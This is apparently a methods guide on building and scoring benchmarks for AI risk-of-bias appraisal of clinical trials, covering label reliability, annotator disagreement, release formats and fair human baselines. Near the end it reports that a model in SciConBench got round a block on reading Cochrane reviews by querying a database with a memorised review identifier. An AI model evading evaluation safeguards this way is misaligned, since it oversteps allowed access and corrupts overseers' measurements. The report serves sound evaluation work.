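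New reviewers agreed with published RoB 2 labels more often in the study by Huang and colleagues that timed reviewers at 31.5 minutes per trial. Their consensus matched Cochrane's ratings on 67.5% to 95% of trials, depending on the domain. For the effect of being assigned a treatment, the overall ratings matched on 17 of 20 trials (95% interval 62% to 97%). They also matched on all 20 trials assessed for the effect of following the treatment, but both sides rated every one of those trials as high risk, so the match is little evidence that they could separate good trials from bad ones. These reviewers had trained for a week, and their comparison labels all came from Cochrane, whereas Gandhi's sample wasn't restricted to Cochrane reviews. Either difference could explain the better result.

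### What this means for borrowed labels

A benchmark that takes its answer key from published reviews inherits these disagreements, along with reviewers' mistakes in using the tool. D'Souza and colleagues summarise two studies of how reviews apply RoB 2. In the first, which covered 208 reviews, researchers couldn't assess whether 34% had followed the guidance, because those reviews had either actually used the older tool or not reported how many primary outcomes they had. Of the rest, 69% had followed it, but only 29% of those with more than one primary outcome had. In the second, the study of 267 non-Cochrane reviews mentioned earlier, fewer than one in ten presented a complete assessment.

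Moore, Higgins and Dwan (2023) describe similar trouble at Cochrane in *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials*. In 19 months as editors there, they often saw review authors rate an entire study or fail to state which effect they were assessing. Such labels are hard to use in a benchmark because a system might be asked about deaths at two years and scored against a rating that reviewers made with pain scores in mind.

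Sahu raises the problem in a letter about a test of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The kappa between the model's ratings and Cochrane's was 0.22, and Sahu points out that nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from the model's errors. A calculation supports this. Suppose a system matches the answer key on 71% of yes-or-no questions and its errors are independent of the key's. The system is then right 80% of the time if the key is right 85% of the time, but 92% of the time if the key is right only 75% of the time.

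However, the reliability figures that Sahu cites don't measure how noisy that key was. The kappa of 0.02 from the physical therapy trials is for the older tool, and the 0.16 from Minozzi's first study is for individual raters who had done no calibration exercise. Cochrane's RoB 2 labels could be considerably more reliable than either figure suggests. A second team would have to relabel some of the same trials to find out.

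### The case for published labels

There are thousands of published labels, and reviewers made them for work that affects medical decisions, often with access to protocols and the trials' investigators. They are the right labels to use if the aim is to predict what a working review team would conclude.

Using many labels from published reviews can also make up for random errors in them. Suppose two systems are right on 80% and 90% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. They score 77% and 86% against an answer key that is right 95% of the time, but 65% and 70% against a key that is right 75% of the time. Detecting the smaller gap equally reliably takes about 3.3 times as many questions, which published reviews can often supply. This works only if the errors in the key are random. If review authors tend to be lenient, adding more of their labels will make the benchmark favor lenient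 systems more reliably.

Several people have usually checked a published rating, but they normally belong to one team and share its habits. They also rarely publish how much they disagreed. The study of ROBINS-I guidance examined 50 reviews more closely. Of these, 34 reported that at least two people had extracted the data, but none reported inter-rater agreement. Only two of the 17 physical therapy reviews gave a figure for it.

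A benchmark builder can improve published labels with little work, first by keeping only ratings that name the result and, for RoB 2, the effect being assessed. The builder can then find trials that two or more reviews have rated, as Saadi and colleagues did, and compare the ratings to estimate how reproducible the labels are.

### Testing a guide with a second team

For newly made labels, the builder can test reproducibility directly:

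1. Freeze the annotation guide and the gold labels, then draw a random sample of trials from the finished benchmark.
2. Recruit people as qualified as the first team who have never worked with its members or seen its labels.
3. Train them from the written guide alone, including its practice examples. If they ask something that the guide doesn't answer, record the question and leave them to decide.
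4. Give them the documents that the first team had, and name the result to be rated.
5. Have them follow the full procedure, with locked first-pass labels, reconciliation and their own adjudicator.
6. Compare the two teams' final labels question by question, and publish the full cross-tables.

The third step is the strictest. In Hartling's study and the physical therapy study, reviewers settled points of interpretation in meetings and may not have added everything they agreed on to the written rules. A trainer can also pass on habits in person, as may have happened in da Costa's experiment. An AI system gets only the written instructions, so a fair test of them uses people who also get only those instructions.

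The sample should be large enough to give a useful estimate. The table assumes a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers and true agreement of 80%, which makes kappa 0.60. The hours are for two annotators at 30 minutes per trial, excluding training and reconciliation.

| Trials | Margin of error, raw agreement | Margin of error, kappa | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±14 points | ±0.29 | 30 |
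| 50 | ±11 points | ±0.22 | 50 |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±0.16 | 100 |
| 200 | ±6 points | ±0.11 | 200 |

About 100 trials is a sensible target for RoB 2. Thirty are enough to expose badly written rules but give only a very rough estimate of agreement. ROBINS-I would take far longer. Saadi and colleagues cite reported times of up to seven hours per study at first and three hours after practice. At three hours per study, two people who each label 100 studies could need 600 hours in total.

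The sample that a second team relabels should include extra reports with rare flaws, as should the set that more than one annotator labels. In a dataset like ROBoto2, the second team could relabel all 35 reports rated high-risk for missing data and a random 100 of the other 486. Its labels might match the originals on 21 of the 35 and 92 of the 100. Overall agreement would then be about 90%, after weighting each group by its share of the dataset. But the second team would have confirmed only 60% of the high-risk ratings, and that figure matters more if the benchmark is meant to test whether systems can find that flaw.

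### Reading a low result

If agreement between the teams is low, the builder should first look at agreement within the second team. If its members also disagreed with one another, they may have been careless, or the reports or the guide may be unclear. If members of each team mostly agreed with one another but the two teams disagreed, the teams probably applied different rules.

The next step is to read both teams' evidence for each disputed label. Bertizzolo and colleagues did this for about half of the trials in their sample, comparing reviewers' written reasons and consulting the trial reports when needed. Different interpretations accounted for 65% to 90% of disagreements, with the lowest share for sequence generation and the highest for blinding of participants and staff. The teams had different information in 24% of disagreements on sequence generation and 19% on allocation concealment,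 usually because one team had contacted the investigators. Missed passages and entry errors were less common, at 1% to 6% each.

Their examples help to separate the causes that a builder needs to tell apart:

| Cause | What the two teams' records look like | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague guide | Same facts, different thresholds or definitions | One review accepts 10% withdrawals as low risk, and another rates the trial high risk because people dropped out | Write a rule and relabel the affected trials |
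| Missing information | One team has a source that the other lacks, or both are guessing from a bare phrase | The report says only "randomised", and one team has asked the investigators how | Supply the same documents, or make "no information" the correct answer |
| Difference of judgement | Same facts and same rule, different conclusions | The teams disagree about whether knowing the treatment could have influenced the outcome | Keep both answers and the reasons |

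Some cases fit more than one row. Of the 88 disagreements about sequence generation that Bertizzolo and colleagues attributed to interpretation, 73 arose because the trial report was incomplete or unclear. Better reporting would have prevented these disagreements, and so would a rule for what reviewers should answer when the only detail reported is "randomised".

The way disagreements are classified can also affect which cause is identified. Yao and colleagues compared the passages and comments that reviewers gave in support of their ratings, and concluded that reviewers most often disagreed because they had extracted different information from the same trial. But two reviewers may quote different sentences because they understand the question differently, so a builder should ask each team whether the other's passage would change its answer. If it would, the team had probably overlooked the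 passage. Otherwise, the teams disagree about the rule or how to apply it.

After rewriting a rule, the builder should have people who took no part in the discussion apply it to new trials, because both original teams now know the disputed cases.

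## Recording and reporting what stayed unresolved

A better rule removes only the disagreements that the old rule caused, so experts with the same rules and documents will still differ on some questions. The builder has to find out why, record the reason and decide what the answer key should contain for those questions.

### Five causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | What discussion can do |
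|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator reads the dropout numbers from the wrong column | Settle it, because the annotator can look again |
| Gap in the guide | The guide has a dropout threshold but leaves open whether each group must meet it | Produce a rule, which the builder must then apply to every trial |
| Missing information | The report calls the trial "blinded" and never says who was blinded | Only get the annotators to agree that the report doesn't say |
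| Different background knowledge | One annotator knows that the drug turns urine orange, so patients could tell who was getting it | Settle it, if that annotator can cite a source |
| Difference of judgement | Both accept that patients could guess their treatment, but disagree about whether guessing changed their pain scores | Make the disagreement clearer, often without ending it |

A benchmark builder needs the annotators' reasons to tell these causes apart, because a split between "yes" and "no" looks the same in the labels whatever caused it.

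Annotators can also reach agreement through discussion without resolving the question. If a report describes a study only as "blinded", two annotators may agree on "probably yes" for whether the staff who measured the outcome were blinded, but their shared answer is still a guess.

### Separating mistakes from defensible answers

The best-known method for telling mistakes from legitimate variation comes from research on language. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence makes the second true ("entailment"), false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether everyone's reasons, including their own, made sense for their labels, without seeing who had written them. A label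 counted as an error if nobody who had given it still endorsed their own reason.

In one pair, the first sentence says that some people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity despite the Jesuit presence there. The second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose "contradiction". One of them also chose "entailment", but the reason given was about a speaker who doesn't understand something and seems to belong to a different pair. In the second round, all four annotators rejected that reason, including the one who wrote it.

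In a harder pair, the first sentence says that the price of a newspaper preprint might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the first sentence gives no upper limit. A third chose "contradiction", reasoning that the text says cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this reason, so it counts as an error. Two colleagues accepted it, however, so a vote among the other annotators would have kept it.

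| Labels kept | Reasons | Different labels per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose author still endorsed the reason | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that at least two of the other three endorsed | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Annotators failed to endorse 11% of the reasons they had written themselves, yet many pairs kept more than one label, so only part of the disagreement was error. The proportions won't carry over to other tasks, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the pairs from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The rise in alpha also means less than it seems, since removing disputed labels automatically raises agreement.

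People miss some errors when they check their own answers, because they defend what they wrote. Either the annotator who wrote the reason or the other annotators rejected 153 of the reasons for "neutral". In 92 of those cases, the writer still stood by the reason.

The verdicts also depend on who gives them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data with a statistical model that separates the difficulty of an item from stable differences between people, and estimated how much each affected whether a judge accepted someone's label. Some judges were stricter than others, and the judge mattered slightly more than the sentence pair (a variance of 1.16 against 0.94). Who wrote the label mattered very little (0.02). With only four annotators these estimates are rough, but a builder should be wary of letting one person decide which labels were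 mistakes.

Chew and colleagues also advise builders to clarify the items and improve the instructions if most of the variation comes from difficult items. If it comes from stable differences between annotators, they advise preserving the separate labels. But they warn that stable differences can also arise when some annotators share a bad shortcut or lack expertise. Suppose a psychiatrist and a statistician always disagree about dropouts in depression trials. The labels would show the same pattern whether both views are defensible or the psychiatrist knows something that the statistician doesn't.

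A second round of checking took each of Weber-Genzel's annotators about 15 hours, after about 26 hours on the first round. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried to save that time by having language models write and check the reasons. Three of their four models produced reasons for all three labels on every pair, and the fourth came close, whereas the human annotators had found reasons for 1.76 labels on average. A reason written by a model is therefore weak evidence that a label is defensible. The models also rated their reasons more highly when given them one at a time. Llama-3.3-70B gave single reasons an average score of 0.85, but 0.65 when given all its reasons for a pair together.

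Zuo and colleagues found that a newly trained model improved more when they removed errors flagged by models than when they removed errors flagged by people. This supports using the method to clean training data, but the test doesn't measure whether each flag is right, which the builder of an answer key needs to know.

The human version could work for evidence appraisal with some changes. The coordinator would show each disputed question to several annotators, with all the answers, passages and reasons side by side and the names removed. This has to happen before the reconciliation meeting, where everyone learns who wrote what. It also requires at least three annotators, because with only two, each would know that the other wrote whatever they didn't. Weber-Genzel's annotators needed about 28 seconds per judgement, but appraisers would need longer because they have to open the trial report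 and check the passage.

### What to record for each item

The record should let an outsider follow a label from the first reading of the report to the answer key. The example below uses an invented trial of a depression drug, with 100 people in each group and 24 missing outcomes in total.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Depression score at eight weeks, effect of being assigned the drug |
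| Question | Is it likely that missing outcomes depended on their true values? |
| Guide version | 1.3 |
| Annotator A, first-pass label | Probably yes, confidence 70% |
| A's passage and reason | Flow chart: 15 of the 24 "withdrew consent". People who stay depressed often leave trials. |
| Annotator B, first-pass label | Probably no, confidence 60% |
| B's passage and reason | Flow chart: 13 missing in one group and 11 in the other, for similar reasons. Nothing connects leaving with depression. |
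| Cause at first | Different background knowledge |
| Discussion | A cited a study of dropout in depression trials. B accepted that this happens but saw no sign of it here. |
| Who changed | Nobody, though B's confidence fell to 55% |
| Adjudicator C | Working alone: probably yes. After reading both reasons: either answer is defensible. |
| Route | Unresolved |
| Cause that remains | Difference of judgement |
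| Effect on the domain rating | High risk with A's answer, some concerns with B's |

The record has two cause codes, the first and the last, because discussion can remove one cause of a disagreement and expose another. Storing only the last code would hide that the guide could have included a fact about depression, while storing only the first would make the disagreement look like one that a citation could settle.

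The route has four possible values: agreed at once, reconciled, adjudicated and unresolved. The adjudicator must be allowed to choose "unresolved". Otherwise every hard question is recorded as "adjudicated" and looks as settled as a simple counting error that was corrected. Recording who changed their answer makes it possible to check for deference, as described earlier. Recording how each dispute affects the domain rating shows which disputes matter, and those that leave the rating unchanged can wait.

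Annotators need to know whether "confidence 70%" means a 70% chance that the answer is right or a 70% chance that a colleague would agree. These differ on a question with no clear right answer. The second is easier to check, because the benchmark's builder can compare the stated confidence with how often colleagues agreed.

Written reasons take the most time to record. Two annotators answering 22 questions on each of 200 trials would write 8,800 of them, and at 30 seconds each that adds 73 hours to roughly 200 hours of labelling. Annotators can save time by highlighting a passage for every answer but writing a reason only for "probably yes" and "probably no", where they have had to infer something. They can write the other reasons later if a dispute arises. But an annotator who writes a reason after hearing about a dispute may defend the answer instead of reporting the thinking that led to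 it, so the record should show when each reason was written.

### Four ways to treat an unresolved item

| Treatment | Entry in the key for the example | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | None | The remaining labels are more reliable | Hard questions disappear |
| Force a label | Probably yes | Every item has one answer | Users can't see that the experts split |
| Mark it as contested | Probably yes, with a flag | Users can analyse flagged items separately | The flag doesn't show who thought what, or why |
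| Keep every label | A: probably yes; B: probably no; C: either | Users can reconstruct any of the other three treatments | The data are harder to use, and mistakes may pass for opinions |

Dropping items changes what a benchmark tests, as filtering by unanimity did in the benchmark on conflicting studies. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also dropped items in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, which tested whether language models could extract from research papers the details of how people had annotated data. They kept 41 of 61 papers. They excluded a paper if annotators still disagreed, after a third opinion, about how many annotation tasks it contained, or if at least two annotators found more than three tasks in it. The best model matched the labels for the remaining papers 79.9% of the time. Kunilovskaya and colleagues then ran it on a much larger collection, which probably includes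 papers as confusing as the 20 they excluded, so its error rate there may be higher. They report the exclusions and the reasons for them, as any builder who drops items should.

In the example, forcing a label gives "probably yes" because two of the three people chose it when working alone. A different adjudicator could have led to the other label, and the answer key would look equally certain.

One way to mark doubt is to add intermediate labels. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that carries out systematic reviews and a set of human labels for testing it. Some of the labels concern GRADE, in which a serious problem lowers the certainty rating by one level and a very serious one by two. The scheme also has a "borderline serious" label, which allows either. This preserves some of the doubt, but the label is the same whether two annotators both hesitated or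 were each certain of different answers. Exact-match scoring will also mark "serious" as wrong when the key says "borderline serious".

Keeping every label is the only one of the four treatments that lets users switch to another. They can use the individual labels to drop contested items, take a majority or add a flag, but they can't recover those labels from a key that contains only the results.

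### One gold label or every label

There is a good case for a single gold label. Many appraisal questions have a right answer, even if it is hard to find in the trial report. For example, the investigators either generated the allocation sequence by computer or they didn't. RoB 2's rules can produce a rating only if each signalling question has one answer, and a review team has to settle on one rating before it can use the trial. A single label is also easier to score and explain.

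Small panels are a further reason, because their labels are weak evidence of what experts in general think. If two annotators split, a soft label would put 50% on each answer, but the exact 95% interval for the share of experts who would choose the first answer runs from 1% to 99%. If three annotators split two to one, the interval for the majority answer still runs from 9% to 99%. Paying 100 experts to read the same trial report is unrealistic, but language researchers can collect that many labels because their items are short. The collection from which Weber-Genzel and colleagues took their sentence pairs has labels from 100 people for each pair.

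Individual labels are worth publishing even without an estimate of that share. With them, readers can calculate whichever agreement coefficient they prefer, look for an annotator with unusual habits, or test whether combining the labels differently changes the results. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that Weber-Genzel's four annotators used the three labels in different proportions and concluded that annotators "are not interchangeable". A key that merges their labels hides these differences. If new facts emerge later, such as how a trial's investigators concealed the allocation sequence, readers can also see which annotators were right and what they had relied on.

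The main objection to publishing a minority label is that it may be a mistake, and publication would give it undeserved credibility. In the Jesuits example, the four annotators gave five labels between them, so a soft label built from the raw data would put 20% on "entailment", an answer that none of them would defend. For 129 of the 878 distinct labels in the whole dataset (15%), no annotator who had given the label still endorsed it.

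But this is a reason to check labels before using them and to publish the results. A benchmark's builders can release every first-pass label with the annotator's reason for it, and note whether the annotator still endorses it and whether colleagues do. Soft labels would then use only the answers that survived the check. Withdrawn answers would stay in the file to help estimate how often annotators make mistakes.

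Deleting minority labels is also risky, because the dissenter may be the only one who read a relevant footnote. Checks can err in either direction, as with the preprint pair, where the author withdrew a label that two colleagues accepted. If the file contains both verdicts, readers can decide which standard to apply.

Benchmark builders can release both gold labels and individual experts' labels. The most useful release has a gold label for each item the experts settled, a flag on each item they didn't, and a second file with every first-pass label.

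### The Unjournal's separate ratings

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes their evaluations openly. It doesn't accept or reject papers, so the experts don't have to agree. Each expert rates the paper as a percentile on seven criteria and gives a 90% credible interval, the range they think has a 90% chance of containing the right value.

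The intervals help readers interpret disagreements. Suppose one expert rates a paper's methods at the 60th percentile, with an interval from 40 to 80, and another at the 75th, with an interval from 60 to 90. The intervals overlap, so the experts may not disagree much. If their ratings were 40 (30 to 50) and 80 (70 to 90), the intervals wouldn't overlap, and the average would be 60, which neither expert finds plausible. One may have spotted a flaw that the other missed, so an editor would do better to read both reports than to average the scores.

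Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, used these ratings to test OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and several other models on 60 papers. They treated the experts' ratings as a "high-quality but noisy reference signal", not as the truth. GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers by overall quality agreed with the human evaluators' rankings at least as well as those rankings agreed with each other. The researchers could make this comparison only because The Unjournal had published each evaluator's ratings separately. With a single consensus rating per paper, they could have measured how closely the model matched the consensus, but not how closely another expert would have.

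The evaluators also predict which tier of journal will publish the paper. The eventual outcome gives a check that doesn't depend on anyone's rating, though Klotzbücher and colleagues point out that it isn't a measure of true quality.

Evidence appraisal can copy only part of this approach, because many signalling questions are about what the investigators did, whereas a percentile for overall quality is an opinion. An expert who misread a table should have the chance to correct the mistake, which may go unnoticed without discussion. It makes sense to reconcile slips, missed passages and gaps in knowledge first, then keep the remaining differences of judgement as separate answers with a statement of confidence.

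### What papers report now

Most papers give too little detail for a reader to judge how their authors handled disagreement. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers in which people had evaluated long texts written by AI. They counted a point as covered if a paper gave any information about it, and more than half of the papers covered seven or fewer of the 20 points. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used the model described above to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology.

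| Detail | Share reporting it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% of tasks | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
| Number of annotators | 77% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
| Inter-annotator agreement | 51% of papers with more than one annotator | Mei and colleagues |
| Published annotation guidelines | 34.1% of tasks | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
| How disagreements were resolved | about 30% of papers | Mei and colleagues |
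| Annotators' training | 18.7% of tasks | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |

Authors usually say who did the labeling and how much labeling there was. They are much less likely to say how they trained the labelers or handled disagreements. When Mei and colleagues found a reported method for resolving disagreements, it was most often a majority vote (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and some form of consensus (17%).

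Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) found much the same in an older survey, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. They examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets and rated the quality control as subpar in 30% of those they could assess. Most adjudication was by majority vote, and only three datasets used a probabilistic method such as Dawid and Skene's.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found no clear data audit or expert review in 31 of 56 medical benchmarks. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) put the median completeness of documentation at 10.7% across 635 AI benchmarks of all kinds, although their software collects the information automatically and may miss some of it.

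The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), which Kottner and colleagues published in 2011, already cover part of the problem. Among other things, authors should describe the raters, state whether the raters worked independently, and give the uncertainty of each estimate. Klie and colleagues call GRRAS a good start, but note that it was meant for clinical trials and deals only with agreement. A benchmark paper that follows it will describe the first-pass labels well but can still leave out how they became gold labels.

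The more an answer key's labels depend on discussion, the more a reader needs to know how many were settled that way. Mei and colleagues suggest that authors who resolve disagreements by discussion may not need to report agreement at all, but that would be wrong for an answer key.

### A useful table and what it leaves out

Xie and colleagues publish a short table that more benchmark papers should copy. Two researchers labelled every item independently, and the table gives the number of items on which their labels matched before any discussion.

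| Type of label | Labels | Matched at first | Discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias (RoB 2) | 896 | 858 (95.8%) | 38 |
| Certainty of evidence (GRADE) | 600 | 567 (94.5%) | 33 |

This means discussion affected about one label in 20. Agreement is much higher than in most of the RoB 2 studies described earlier, and the table doesn't contain enough information to explain why.

The 896 labels combine 704 answers to signalling questions, 160 domain ratings and 32 overall ratings. If eight of the 38 disputes were about overall ratings, the researchers agreed on only 75% of the overall ratings. A dispute over one signalling question can also change the domain rating and then the overall rating, so the 38 disputed labels could come from as few as 13 original disagreements. When both researchers skip a question because an earlier answer ruled it out, the skipped question may count as a match.

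The table has no chance-corrected agreement and no results for individual questions. It gives the number of labels discussed, but not how many stayed unresolved, who changed their mind or why they had differed. The paper describes the annotators only as "two researchers", so readers can't tell whether they had used RoB 2 before. These gaps matter because some of the paper's figures rest on very few labels. Only 13 of the 32 results have an overall rating of high risk, and MetaRigor found nine of them, or 69%. Changing one of those ratings would move the 69% by several points.

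A fuller table has one row per question. The numbers here are invented, for a benchmark of 200 trials:

| Question | Trials it applied to | Agreed at once | Reconciled | Adjudicated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the allocation sequence random? | 200 | 184 (92%) | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Were data available for nearly all participants? | 200 | 170 (85%) | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Is it likely that missing outcomes depended on their true values? | 60 | 38 (63%) | 8 | 6 | 8 (13%) |
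| All three | 460 | 392 (85%) | 49 | 11 | 8 (2%) |

The last row looks reassuring, but all the unresolved items belong to one question, where they make up 13% of the total. Alongside such a table, a benchmark paper should report:

- a chance-corrected coefficient for each question, with its confidence interval and the cross-table behind it
- how many disputes had each cause, and who assigned the cause codes
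- how the key treats unresolved items, including the number dropped
- the version of the guide that produced the labels, and the documents that annotators could read
- the annotators' training, clinical field and experience with the appraisal tool, and whether any of them had worked on the trials

Builders should calculate these figures directly from the released records, because even careful researchers can report inconsistent numbers. Mei and colleagues offer a model reporting paragraph based on their own study. It gives agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. The model paragraph also omits that the annotators worked on separate batches of papers after training, so most papers had only one annotator.

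### Protecting the annotators

Publishing individual labels can expose the people who gave them. An expert may not want colleagues to know that they rated a famous trial as having a high risk of bias, or that they withdrew a tenth of their answers. Replacing names with codes gives less protection when the panel is small. If the paper thanks five experts and the data describe annotator 3 as a paediatric physiotherapist with 20 years' experience, others in the field can work out who that is. Experts' written reasons may also identify them by their style or by references to their own work.

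A builder can identify each expert by the same code throughout, so that readers can still detect each expert's habits, and describe professional backgrounds only for the panel as a whole. If comparing groups matters, such as clinicians and methodologists, the data can also include each expert's group, provided each group has several members. The builder can remove identifying remarks from the experts' written reasons, or share the full text only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

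Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers to say more about annotators, but warn against collecting sensitive personal details without need. For risk-of-bias labels, an annotator's experience with the assessment tool is relevant, but their political views almost never are. Before annotators label anything, they should know what the benchmark's builder will publish about them and their work. If an annotator objects after the release, removing their labels would change the agreement figures and possibly the answer key, and earlier copies would still circulate.

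## Scoring AI systems when experts disagree

Even careful labelling leaves some wrong labels in the answer key and some questions on which experts still disagree. Both affect how to interpret an AI system's score, as does the choice of human score to compare it with.

### How wrong labels cap the score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and its answer key is wrong on 60 of them. A system that appraises every trial correctly scores 94%, while one that has learned to repeat the annotators' errors scores 100% despite being right on only 94% of the questions.

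Most systems make errors of their own. If p is the share of questions a system gets right, e is the share of wrong labels, and the two kinds of error are independent, then

score = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If a system's errors are independent of the errors in the answer key, a system that is right 90% of the time scores 85.2% when 6% of the labels are wrong. A builder who knows the label error rate, e, can work backwards from the score to the system's true accuracy, p, but only if that independence holds. A score of 97% on this 1,000-item benchmark would rule out independence, because at most 940 of the 970 matches could be with correct labels, so the system must have repeated at least 30 of the key's 60 errors.

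The cap on a perfect system's score is much lower if the system has to match several labels at once. If each of RoB 2's 22 signalling questions has a 6% chance of a wrong label, independently of the others, all 22 labels are right for only 0.94²² = 26% of trials, and a perfect system would match the complete assessment only on those trials.

A system with web access can also match wrong labels by looking them up. SciConBench takes its reference conclusions from Cochrane reviews, so Jung and colleagues blocked AI agents from reading those reviews. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evaded the block by sending a review's identifier, which it had memorised, to a database of medical papers. The researchers then prevented this. Across the systems tested, the block lowered a combined score for correctness and coverage by 0.020 to 0.172, and the best system scored 0.337 out of 1 with the block. SciConBench tests conclusions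 rather than appraisal, but systems can look up published risk-of-bias ratings just as easily.

### Annotators scored against their own consensus

Researchers often report a human score next to the AI's so readers can tell what a good score is. The comparison is unfair if the people being scored also wrote the answer key.

Suppose two annotators agree on a share a of the items, and the consensus always takes one of their labels. Both match the consensus on the items where they agreed. On each of the others, one matches and the other doesn't. Their average accuracy is therefore

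a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2

This figure can't fall below 50%, even if the annotators never agree. Two people who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree half the time and score 75% on average.

An AI system doesn't help set the consensus it is scored against, so it can score lower than an equally accurate annotator. In the earlier example, two annotators are each right 85% of the time, make independent errors and settle 80% of their disputes correctly. They average 87% against their own consensus, while an AI system that is also right 85% of the time scores 80%. The system would have to be right about 94% of the time to score 87%.

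*Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of comparison with models that are now old. It used existing PRISMA and AMSTAR ratings of 112 systematic reviews, and PRECIS-2 ratings of 56 trials. PRECIS-2 is a tool for judging how closely a trial resembles ordinary care. The implied agreement in the table comes from solving the formula for *a*.

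| Tool | Rater A against consensus | Rater B against consensus | Implied agreement between raters | Reported agreement | Best AI model against consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 90% | 79% | 91% | 70% |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 89% | 78% | 88% | 74% |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 73% | 48% | 57% | 55% |

The raters agreed more often than the formula implies, so the consensus label can't always have matched one of theirs. On PRISMA, the raters gave different answers to 235 of the 2,619 items they both rated, but rater B differed from the consensus on 252. On at least 17 items, the consensus therefore differed from an answer both raters had given. On PRECIS-2, the consensus matched neither rater on 22 to 44 of the 504 items. Some of these may be compromises, because PRECIS-2 uses a scale and the consensus can fall between two ratings.

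The formula therefore gives the highest average score that two raters can reach at a given level of agreement. The human scores in this study were below that maximum but had an advantage over the AI scores, because the raters' own labels went into the consensus. The same problem affects the study's most promising result, which is that when rater A and Claude 2 gave the same PRISMA answer, as they did on 65% of items, it matched the consensus 96% of the time. Woelfle and colleagues suggest that a second person might need to rate only the remaining items, but the 96% was measured against a consensus that rater A had helped form.

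Percentage scores can also overstate a model's ability. The best AI score on PRECIS-2, 55%, came from GPT-3.5, whose kappa was only 0.04. Most of the trials resembled ordinary care, so a model that favoured that answer could match many labels with little appraisal.

### A fair human baseline

The remedy is to score people and AI against labels that neither helped to make. A benchmark builder can collect three independent labels per item, have two annotators agree on a consensus label, and score the third annotator and the AI against it. In the example above, the third annotator would score 80%, the same as an equally accurate AI. Rotating the annotators' roles keeps the result from depending on one person. Labels from a separate team also work. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, compared both review authors and ChatGPT-o3 with an outside panel.

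A benchmark builder with only two annotators can still compare how often the AI agrees with each annotator to how often the annotators agree with each other. In SciConBench, two doctors judged whether a review supported each fact. They agreed on 69.1% of facts, and the AI grader agreed with each doctor about as often. The grader's 83.0% agreement with the final labels isn't comparable to the 69.1%, which measures agreement between the two doctors.

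Human scores from other studies are a poor substitute for a second human rating of the same trials. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four models from spring 2025 against published ratings. On 100 trials rated with the older Cochrane tool, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. On 100 trials rated with RoB 2, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.13. The researchers describe this as typical of trained human reviewers, who they say usually reach 0.15 to 0.20 with RoB 2. But nobody rated these 100 trials a second time, so the study can't show how well a person would have matched the published ratings.

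The models also differed greatly in ways that kappa doesn't show. The reported rates imply that 20 trials were rated high risk under RoB 2 in the answer key. Gemini Flash 2.0 had the highest kappa and found one of them, while ChatGPT o3 had the lowest and found 11. If the published ratings are right, ChatGPT o3 also wrongly rated 18 other trials as high risk.

Nyrhi and colleagues conclude that the models were too strict. That may be true, but lenient published ratings could explain part of the result, because Gandhi's human panel was also stricter than review authors on most of the trials where they differed. Missing trial protocols probably explain little of the result, because agreement on the overall rating hardly changed when the researchers replaced the models' ratings for selective reporting with the published ones wherever a protocol was unavailable. The models were also inconsistent,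 with a kappa of only 0.34 to 0.52 between their first and repeated RoB 2 assessments.

### Four ways to score contested items

Suppose five experts rate the risk of bias from missing data in one trial. Three choose "high" and two choose "some concerns", and a check of their reasons finds both answers defensible. A benchmark could score a system's answer in several ways:

- **Single answer.** The majority label, "high", gets one point and anything else gets none.
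- **Any defensible answer.** Both "high" and "some concerns" get one point.
- **Soft label.** The key stores 60% "high" and 40% "some concerns", and the score depends on how far the system's answer is from that distribution.
- **Separate scores.** The builder reports results for agreed and contested items separately, with a suitable rule for each.

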